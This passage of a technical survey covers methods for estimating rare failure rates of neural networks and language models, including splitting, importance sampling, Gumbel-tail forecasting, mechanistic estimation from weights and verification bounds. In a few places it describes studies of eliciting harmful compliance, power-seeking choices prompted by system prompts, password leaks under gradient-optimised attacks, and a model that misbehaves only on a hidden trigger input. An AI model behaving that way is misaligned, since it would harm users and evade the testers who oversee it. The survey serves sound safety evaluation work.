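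Φ(x) = 1 if ‖J(x)‖ > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where ‖J(x)‖ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian. The probability of this event is the share of inputs in the high-sensitivity regime, and the tester doesn't need to know any correct answers. For splitting, ‖J(x)‖ can itself be the score, with levels at, say, 2, 5 and 20 times the median.

This takes more computation than checking an output, because computing the largest singular value takes several passes through the network and following the gradient of ‖J(x)‖ requires second derivatives. A version that needs less computation draws a small random change δ with each input and counts how often ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖/‖δ‖ exceeds τ. But a random δ mostly misses the sensitive directions, so this event can be far rarer than the first. δ also has to be large enough to outweigh rounding errors.

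Published work on the statistical robustness of networks has mostly estimated the probability that the output crosses a safety threshold, which is related to the probability of a large Jacobian norm. An early example, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar, 2019), applied adaptive splitting to image classifiers and moved the images by random steps, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026). Its intermediate levels are values of a safety score, not of the Jacobian. The language-model methods from 2026 also define their events by outputs. The formulas apply equally well to a Jacobian norm, but the evidence for their accuracy comes from events defined by outputs.

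### Random inputs

A language model's failure can be rare because few inputs cause it or because the model seldom samples the failing output. Testers would almost certainly miss the first kind if they repeated a single prompt, and would miss the second if they always took the most probable token.

Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a random text makes a model output a particular token under greedy decoding. Importance sampling over texts often finds no such text and returns an estimate of zero. Their method, GA-AMLS, instead applies adaptive splitting to the model's internal state just before the final matrix. It scores each state by the target token's logit minus the largest other logit, and the model outputs the target token when this score reaches zero.

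The method first fits a probability distribution to the internal states that ordinary inputs produce. The random steps drift towards states more probable under this distribution, and the rising levels push the sample towards states that produce the target token. The method needs the model's activations and final layers but does not need gradients through the whole model.

The tests covered transformers with one, two and four layers, eight distributions of random text, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from an earlier benchmark by Wu and Hilton, who ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%.

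An evaluation also needs a rule for comparing wrong estimates. In a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The rule that Parulekar and Liu propose charges an estimate p of a true probability q

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high receives about the same penalty as one ten times too low. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times the penalty for the high one.

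The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the smallest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, a simpler method called QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. QLD combines components of different internal states as if they were independent.

GA-AMLS was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. Across the estimators, the standard deviation of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000). The worst underestimates came from poor fits to the distribution of internal states, and extra sampling does not correct these. Some of the states the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

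### Editing whole texts

The other three methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often sampling produces a certain kind of output. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from physics called transition path sampling. It starts from a complete text, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If φ measures the property of interest, the new text replaces the old one with probability

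min(1, e^(−λ(φ(new) − φ(old)))).

With λ = −1, the procedure always accepts an ending that raises φ and accepts one that lowers it by 2 about 14% of the time. The model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the new ending. (This simple form holds for texts of fixed length and evenly random cuts.) After many edits, texts appear with a probability proportional to e^(−λφ) times their original probability. The weight that undoes this tilt is

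w = Z(λ)e^(λφ),

where Z(λ) is the original average of e^(−λφ). Nobody knows Z(λ) in advance, so Dorman and colleagues sample at several values of λ and solve for all the constants together. The method needs only texts and a score, so in principle it works without access to a model's weights.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, an oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests its sampling method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. It examines two properties of the generated text: its log probability and a readability index, for which high values are unwanted in such stories. For each property, the method generated about 400 million tokens, and the paper compares the results with 4.2 million directly sampled texts, which took about the same number of tokens. According to the paper's lay summary,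 the method can find texts with properties that occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

Direct sampling recorded nothing that far into the tail, so no independent measurement confirms such small figures. In parts of the tail, the estimates from the full runs differed from those from the first half of each run by almost as much as the estimates themselves. Dorman and colleagues therefore think the order of magnitude is likely to be right, but not the exact values.

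Many of the least readable stories were a syllable repeated dozens of times. The model still gave these texts a high probability, as one would expect if each repetition makes the next more likely.

Yang and colleagues tested the editing method on events with verified probabilities. It accurately estimated the probabilities of fairly common events but recorded no occurrences of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own competing method. They attribute the failure to the method's small edits, which rarely reach isolated groups of texts. Yang and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and the events they used were the appearance of single tokens, not extreme values of a gradual score. Dorman and colleagues themselves say that sparse events need a smoothly varying substitute to guide the sampling.

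### Sampling from a retrained copy

In iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, the proposal is a copy of the language model with slightly changed weights. The copy assigns its own probability to each token, so the weight of a whole text is a product over its L tokens:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] · [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] · … · [p(y_L | earlier tokens)/q(y_L | earlier tokens)].

Small differences in the ratio at each token compound into large differences in the weight. Over 50 tokens, a ratio of 0.9 at each token gives a weight of 0.005, while a ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of 117.

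Training the copy takes 300 steps. At each step, the copy generates 128 texts, and an update increases a signal correlated with the event while penalizing departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty gets stronger if the sample weights become too uneven. The signal is needed because the event itself almost never occurs at first. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. Harmless deletions would only waste samples, but a signal that missed some ways of deleting data could make the estimate far too low.

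Yang and colleagues checked the method on events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a given token v appearing anywhere in a text. The probability that v first appears at some position is the average of p(v | earlier tokens) over texts that don't contain it yet. Adding these probabilities over all positions gives the probability of the event. Every sampled text contributes to this sum even if v never appears, so the reference values have errors of only about 1% at probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

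The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. It gives the number of samples at which 95% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computation, including training.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the copy | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
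| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |

The first row is an average over ten tokens, and the other rows are for ten-token texts. For the three word combinations, the direct figures are 3 divided by the probability, because at this tolerance the main risk is seeing no events. Training is worthwhile only for rare events. The smaller savings for combinations suggest that events that can happen in several ways are harder to cover evenly.

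The method also worked on the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, but it usually saved fewer samples and had larger errors. Yang and colleagues had an informative training signal for every event, but someone testing for realistic failures may not have one.

### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues' method starts many texts from the same prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished texts into groups, then copies texts in some groups and drops texts in others while keeping each group's total weight the same. The original model then continues all of the resulting texts, so the method needs no proposal distribution.

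Suppose there are 100 unfinished texts with a weight of 0.01 each, and 10 of them look likely to become toxic. The tester resamples those 10 to get 50 texts and the other 90 to get another 50, dividing each group's total weight equally among its new texts. Each likely-toxic text then has a weight of 0.10/50 = 0.002, and each of the others has 0.90/50 = 0.018. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts that turn out toxic. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate noisier, but it is unbiased for any choice of groups because resampling doesn't change the expected total weight of any kind of text.

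A toxicity score is not very informative for the first few words of a story, so Liu and colleagues grouped texts by the model's internal states at early checkpoints and by the score at later ones.

A test of this method on TinyStories-33M used 14,336 samples per run. For one prompt, a million direct samples gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One version of the method averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over repeated runs, an apparent error of 1%. This agreement is partly luck, because the direct estimate is based on about 13 toxic stories, which implies an error of 28%, and the average over the runs has a standard error of roughly 25%.

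The spread between runs is more informative. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for direct sampling with the same number of samples, so the new method needed about half as many samples for the same precision. By the same calculation, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk did worse than direct sampling on this prompt. The new method returned zero in 6% of runs, while about 84% of direct sampling runs of this size would produce no toxic story and so return zero.

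The method's samples can be reused when the definition of the event changes, because they come from the original model. In the experiment that enlarged the events by lowering the toxicity threshold, the versions that used internal states gave estimates within 3% of the direct figures for every enlarged event.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests. For the request with the lowest compliance rate in their main results, which was about illegal goods, direct sampling gave an estimate of 0.25%, their method 0.31%, and LMTailRisk 0.57%, while Twisted SMC found no cases of compliance. Direct sampling can measure rates this high, so the experiment tests their method on a modern model but not on very rare events.

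### Requirements and reference values

| Method | Source of randomness | Access needed | Second model | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | Input | Activations and final layers | No | 4.3 billion direct samples, to 10⁻⁹ with 48% error |
| Editing whole texts | Sampled output | Texts only | No | 4.2 million direct samples, none in the far tail |
| Iterative unalignment | Sampled output | Weights and gradients | Yes, a retrained copy | Calculated probabilities, to 10⁻⁹ with about 1% error |
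| Weighted ensembles | Sampled output | Unfinished texts, plus activations for the best results | No | A million direct samples, to about 10⁻⁵ |

A tester with access only to a model's texts can use the editing method or weighted ensembles grouped by score alone. These ensembles are less reliable, since they did worse than direct sampling on the toxic-story prompt.

The most demanding checks, at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, involve single tokens, which make precise reference values possible. The checks stop near 10⁻⁵ for toxic stories and at a fraction of a percent for harmful requests to a modern model. An estimate that an agent deletes important data once in a billion runs would therefore go well beyond what anyone has verified. The tester could loosen the definition of the event until direct sampling can measure its probability, then compare that measurement with the estimator's result for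 the same definition. A mismatch would show that the estimator is faulty, but agreement wouldn't prove that the sampler still covers every kind of failure under the stricter definition.

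## Forecasting rare failures that no test has produced

Importance sampling and splitting estimate a failure rate by producing failures under altered conditions, so if they produce none, their estimate is zero. Two lines of research try to estimate the risk without any examples of the failure. One extrapolates from the test cases that came closest to failing. The other uses the network's weights to calculate how likely its internal values are to combine to cause a failure.

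### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

An ordinary safety test samples one answer per query and records whether the answer was harmful. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, the results don't distinguish a query that would produce harm once in a thousand tries from one that would need a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that this fixed query produces the behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

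1. Draw m test queries from the distribution that the model will meet in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest has an estimated survival probability of S = i/m, which is the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores.
5. For n queries in use, find the score that a share 1/n of queries should reach, ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

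The score stretches both ends of the probability scale. A p of 10⁻¹⁰ has a score of −3.1, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. Any score converts back to a number between 0 and 1, so the line always gives a valid probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores lie on a line from −3 to −2. The top score corresponds to a p of about 0.0006, so the riskiest query would produce harm about once in 1,600 tries. From the tenth-highest score to the highest, S falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000 while the score rises by 1. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries should therefore raise the top score by 1. The forecast p for the riskiest query is 6.6% among 10,000 queries, 37% among 100,000 and 69% among a million.

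### Why the tail might be a straight line

The reason for fitting a line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to a limit, the limit has one of three forms. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

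P(maximum ≤ x) = e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

For large x the inner exponential is small, so the chance of exceeding x is about e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't determine which form applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel form by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing effort rises. Trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the highest p might follow a similar law, though the analogy doesn't prove that it does.

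Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that a Gumbel limit does not guarantee an exact line. Maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the scores' survival probability bends downwards. One normal value in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. The line through these two points puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. This forecast is too high, which is the cautious direction, but it would be too low if the tail thinned out more slowly than the line.

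The other assumption is that the test set includes queries from the part of the tail that matters. Ten points can lie on a perfect line and still provide no information about a kind of query that the test set left out.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries that tried to elicit harmful information. Measuring p by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments instead used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes a single forward pass. The researchers split the queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment.

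They also generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to a task) and measured how likely each was to make a model choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in a test set (equivalently, a log-normal distribution to −log p). The table gives the forecasts' average error in orders of magnitude.

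| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make the key word likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in use | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The log-normal fit does worse because it depends mostly on typical queries, which are poor predictors of the riskiest ones.

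For the harmful sentence, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the score that one query in n should reach, and the highest of n queries exceeds that score about 63% of the time. An unbiased forecast would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases, rather than the 50% that Jones and colleagues assume, so a rate of 34% indicates a clear tendency to forecast too high. For 10,000 queries in deployment, increasing the number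 of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 but hardly changed the log-normal error.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half in 75% of cases. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, although a key word is still a rough sign of useful instructions.

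A forecast can also show that at least one harmful answer is likely across many queries, even when each query has only a tiny chance of eliciting one.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and models wrote all the queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries. But in a related experiment on choosing between two query-writing models, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

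### When the test misses a group of failures

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error for the highest score into parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder.

T comes from fitting a line to a few random points. With ten points and 100 times as many queries in use as in the test, T is positive on average, partly because the method fits log S against the score and then solves for the score. This gives a steeper rise than fitting the score directly, unless the points lie exactly on a line. C comes from the curvature of the tail and can have either sign. G, the occupancy term, is positive when a rare group of high-scoring queries appears in use but not in the test, and it lowers the forecast relative to the outcome.

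The usual repairs don't change G. Fitting the line to more than ten scores or using a more flexible tail distribution changes T and C, but the scores contain no information about the missing group. Correcting the forecast with past errors removes only an average gap. Two test sets with nearly identical scores get nearly identical corrections, even if only one of them was drawn from a population that contains a dangerous group.

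Under-prediction also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with a blocklisted word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they evaluated, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The cause could be a missing group or a tail that thins out more slowly than the line implies.

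To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecasting formula. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly divide a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, compute the forecast from the test set, and use its squared error on the deployment set as a training loss. This can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a risk score.

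In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by gradient search, so about 87% of test sets of 44 prompts contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error for passwords not used in training about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for ordinary fine-tuning against leaks. Both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so forecasting it accurately then matters less.

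A variant that changes the model as little as possible is a better test of whether training can straighten the tail. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password experiment and 3.2-fold on the toxic WildChat prompts. In a navigation task, the main method, forecast-based training, reduced the error 14-fold, and training the agent to collect more reward did about as well (15-fold). When both also got a correction from past errors, forecast-based training reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for reward training.

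The training needs deployment-sized sets of scored prompts that include the rare group. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new sets of the kinds they had trained on. The training can therefore make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast from small tests, but there is no evidence that it does so for a kind nobody has seen.

### Calculating the risk from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without looking for failing inputs or near misses. The method treats the network and a detector for catastrophic outputs as a single network that outputs 0 or 1. It starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution, approximates the distribution of values after the first layer, uses that to approximate the distribution after the second, and continues through the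 last layer. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to 1.

The simplest version describes the values in each layer with a multivariate normal distribution, specified by their means and covariances. A linear step turns one normal distribution into another exactly. After a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method computes the new means and covariances and treats the result as if it were normal.

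Approximating a value's distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation can work well for typical values but badly for the tail. After one ReLU layer, a standard normal value has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Under a normal distribution with those parameters, the probability of exceeding 4 is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 90,000 times higher, because the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

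Another version describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰,

a figure that no amount of testing could measure. But if the 20 features always occur together, it is 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on finding any common cause. A single circumstance that activates all of them on one input in a million would raise the probability by 34 orders of magnitude.

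The proposal itself describes two fundamental flaws in working layer by layer. One is that the description doesn't record how the network computed a value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that can't follow the function treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at 50%.

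The other flaw concerns combinations of internal values that no input can produce. If the distribution includes them, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If it excludes them, it corresponds to some distribution of real inputs, and the estimate is zero unless that distribution includes a failing input, which may be too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center suggests tracking only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution match them.

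### Whether this beats sampling

According to the proposal, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the same organisation, compares methods on the single-token task that Parulekar and Liu later used to test GA-AMLS, their splitting method. Each method could run the model up to 65,536 times.

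Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which required finding texts that produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary texts. One of these, QLD, splits each internal state into the part that makes the token more likely and the remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 texts into about 4.3 billion artificial states, some of which may produce the token even if no text in the sample did. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat direct sampling.

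That ranking relied on information a tester wouldn't normally have. As Parulekar and Liu point out, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. In Parulekar and Liu's own comparison, which didn't use this adjustment, the two methods that work with internal states, GA-AMLS and QLD, did best. But these methods model a single late layer using data from ordinary texts and don't carry a distribution through the whole network, so their success doesn't support the layer-by-layer proposal.

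The Alignment Research Center has since set a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes. The goal is an algorithm that takes an explanation of a network's structure, possibly one that no human could read, and estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with similar computation.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center reports reaching this goal for simple, wide networks with random weights. The algorithm carries an approximate distribution through the layers and never runs the network on an input. In some cases, its error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could reach with similar computation. Direct sampling with that much computation would produce no failures in 99 out of 100 attempts.

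Trained networks are much harder, because training creates connections between values that a simple description misses. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of very small trained networks and says that matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". Language models have billions of parameters, so nobody can yet estimate their failure rates this way.

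### A gradual approach and an isolated regime

The steep sigmoid f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, is a simple test for both routes. If f(x) is the elicitation probability of a failure, it exceeds one half for about one input in 32,000. The highest of 1,000 random inputs is typically near 3.1, where the probability is about e^(−910), too small for repeated sampling to distinguish from zero. The log-probability, however, rises steadily towards the step. One input in 100 has a log-probability above −1,674, and one in 1,000 has one above −910. A line through these two points reaches 50% at one input in about 15,000, roughly twice the true frequency.

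The Gumbel-tail method takes a second logarithm before fitting the line, which spoils the forecast here. The two scores are −7.42 and −6.81, and a line through them reaches 50% only at one input in about 6 × 10¹⁴. Extrapolation can detect a sharp step before any test has crossed it, but only if the approach to the step is nearly straight on the chosen scale. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that their scale often suits language models. A developer could check this by using a smaller test set to forecast the highest scores in a larger one.

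The same calculation works for sensitivity. Below the step, the slope of f is about 1,000 times f, so the logarithm of the slope rises along the same kind of line. A tester could therefore forecast the steep band without testing an input inside it.

Calculating from the weights also works here. The raw score 1000(x − 4) is a linear function of a normal input, so it is normal with mean −4,000 and standard deviation 1,000. It exceeds zero with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is exactly right. The calculation is this easy only because the example has one input and no hidden layers.

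Suppose a model fails every time a query contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one query in 50,000, and the defect doesn't affect other queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the phrase. If the phrase is missing, the model's scores follow the same distribution as those of a model without the defect, so no formula applied to the scores could tell the two models apart. Over 100,000 queries in use, the phrase has an 86% chance of occurring at least once.

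The defect can't be detected in the observed tail, but it can in principle be found in the weights, because some part of the network has to recognise the phrase. A method that identified this part could estimate the failure rate without any observed failures, given how often the phrase occurs. The Alignment Research Center's current methods might miss this part because they fit their descriptions of each layer using an average measure of accuracy, which gives little importance to a feature that almost never matters. The proposal lists finding a better measure as one of its major open problems.

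### When the inputs change

Both routes estimate the failure rate for a stated input distribution. If the inputs in the sigmoid example shift upwards by one standard deviation, the probability of landing beyond the step rises from 32 to 1,350 in a million, or about 43-fold. A forecast that was accurate for the old inputs could therefore be far too low for the new ones.

Jones and colleagues didn't study shifts in the queries a model receives, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries and users may find new purposes for the model. Repeating the forecast on queries from actual use would help with gradual changes, because the highest elicitation probabilities would rise before the failure became common.

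In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. Training the model with the same mismatch reduced the error about 59-fold, almost as much as without a mismatch, but this required samples of the deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two input distributions can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still have very different tails. For example, a new group of users who send one in every million queries barely changes the distribution, but ten million queries would include about ten of theirs.

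Calculating a model's failure probability from its weights can cover a broader input distribution than any test set. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training distribution, or treating a team of human or automated attackers as a random process and estimating the chance that it would ever find a failure. But a model might misbehave only on an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved. If the distribution leaves out that solution, even an exact calculation gives a failure probability of zero.

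## Upper bounds on sensitivity that hold for every input

Sampling and search give only lower bounds on a system's maximum sensitivity. An upper bound is a number that the sensitivity can't exceed anywhere in a stated region, so it rules out any band of higher sensitivity, however narrow. But an upper bound is often far above the true maximum, and tightening it takes more computation, a smaller region or a differently designed network.

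### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is its largest singular value. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so in a network that alternates weight matrices and ReLUs, the global Lipschitz constant is at most this product. For thirty layers, each with a norm of 2, the bound is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

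The network's actual sensitivity may be far lower than the bound, as it was for Pythia. With a score margin of 10, the bound guarantees a safe distance of only about 9 × 10⁻⁹. This guarantee is correct but useless, because the distance is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) includes this method only as a simple baseline, under the name LipNaive.

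The product is more useful if the norms are small by design. Luo reviews training methods that do this, such as clipping the weights or keeping the matrices orthogonal so that each has a norm of 1. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built image networks in which every block shrinks differences by a factor λ below 1, so D blocks shrink them by λ^D. With λ = 0.9, ten blocks shrink them by a factor of 0.35.

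Small norms also limit what a network can learn. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, two inputs 0.1 apart get scores that differ by at most 0.1, even if the right answer changes sharply between them.

### Bounds for one neighbourhood

The steep sigmoid f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)) shows how much a local bound can increase the guaranteed safe distance. Its global Lipschitz constant is 250. At x = 3, with a decision threshold of one half, the score margin is almost 0.5, so the global constant guarantees a safe distance of only 0.5/250 = 0.002. The true distance to the boundary is 1. Between 2.01 and 3.99, the slope never exceeds 0.046, so the output stays within 0.046 of its value at x = 3. The local bound therefore guarantees a safe distance of 0.99, about 500 times as much.

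Within a small region of a ReLU network's input space, many ReLUs are always on or always off. If every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear there, and its sensitivity is exactly the largest singular value of the product of its layers' matrices, which can be far smaller than the product of their norms. As the region grows, more ReLUs can switch, and the bound must cover more on/off combinations.

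### Softmax and attention

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the softmax function has a global Lipschitz constant of ½. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had reported ¼. For ordinary distances the proof is short. If the probabilities are s₁, s₂ and so on, the Jacobian has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on its diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ),

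which is at most ½. The largest singular value of a symmetric matrix can't exceed its largest row sum, so it is also at most ½. It gets close to ½ when two tokens share almost all the probability equally. At temperature T, the constant is 1/(2T).

Softmax is thus a mild step. Standard dot-product attention, which contains a softmax, still lacks a global constant because its scores are products of one token's numbers with another's. Take two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The attention output at the first position is

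w·a + (1 − w)·b, with w = sigmoid(a² − ab).

At a = 0, the function's slope with respect to a is ½ + b²/4, which is 25.5 for b = 10 and 2,500.5 for b = 100. The slope grows without limit as b increases, so no single number bounds it for all inputs.

A finite bound exists once the tokens have a limited size. Troxell and colleagues derive one for the case where every coordinate of every token changes by at most ε. If each token has d coordinates, the score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ changes by at most

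ε√d · ‖M‖ · (‖xᵢ‖ + ‖xⱼ‖) + ε²d‖M‖,

where M is the matrix that combines them. Suppose that d is 4,096, M has norm 1, each token has length 10 and ε is 0.001. The scores can then change by up to about 1.3. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the next step of the derivation multiplies this by 500, which limits the total change in one position's attention weights to about 640. Those weights are probabilities, so their total change can't exceed 2 anyway, and the bound is worthless at this size. The attention networks that Troxell and colleagues tested had at most 32 tokens of at most 16 numbers each.

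Changing the architecture can restore a sensitivity bound that holds for every input. Scaled cosine similarity attention normalises the vectors before multiplying them, which keeps the scores bounded. But the leading term of Nair's bound for it grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is a factor of a million for 1,000 tokens.

For a language model with standard attention, a guarantee therefore has to be limited to a particular prompt or a bounded set of prompts. If it covers only a small distance in embedding space, it may also include no other text, because replacing a single token can move the prompt farther than that.

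### Proving a property by splitting cases

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as "the score for the right answer stays above all others". It searches for a proof that the property holds throughout the region, or for a counterexample. This tests the property more directly than bounding the sensitivity does, since a function can be steep where no answer changes.

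The simplest approach is to compute a range for every value, layer by layer. Suppose that s lies between −1 and 1, and that the score of the right answer is

0.05 + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1),

while the competing score is always 0. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1.1, and the second between 0 and 0.9. Combining the worst ends gives a lower limit of 0.05 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.85, so the proof fails. The calculation has allowed the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 0.9, which no value of s can produce.

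Splitting the region where the ReLUs switch solves the problem:

- If s is below −0.1, both are off and the score is 0.05.
- If s is between −0.1 and 0.1, only the first is on, and the score is s + 0.15, which is at least 0.05.
- If s is above 0.1, both are on, s cancels out and the score is 0.25.

The score is positive in every case, which proves the property. With 50 ReLUs that can each be on or off, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually through branch and bound, which bounds a group of cases together and splits the group only if the bound is too loose. Most modern tools also replace plain ranges with linear formulas in the inputs, so that shared terms like s can cancel. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reports that, on some benchmarks, its tighter bounds without splitting outperformed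 strong verifiers that used splitting.

If time runs out, the verifier returns no answer, but a completed proof rules out counterexamples in the whole region.

### What verifiers can handle

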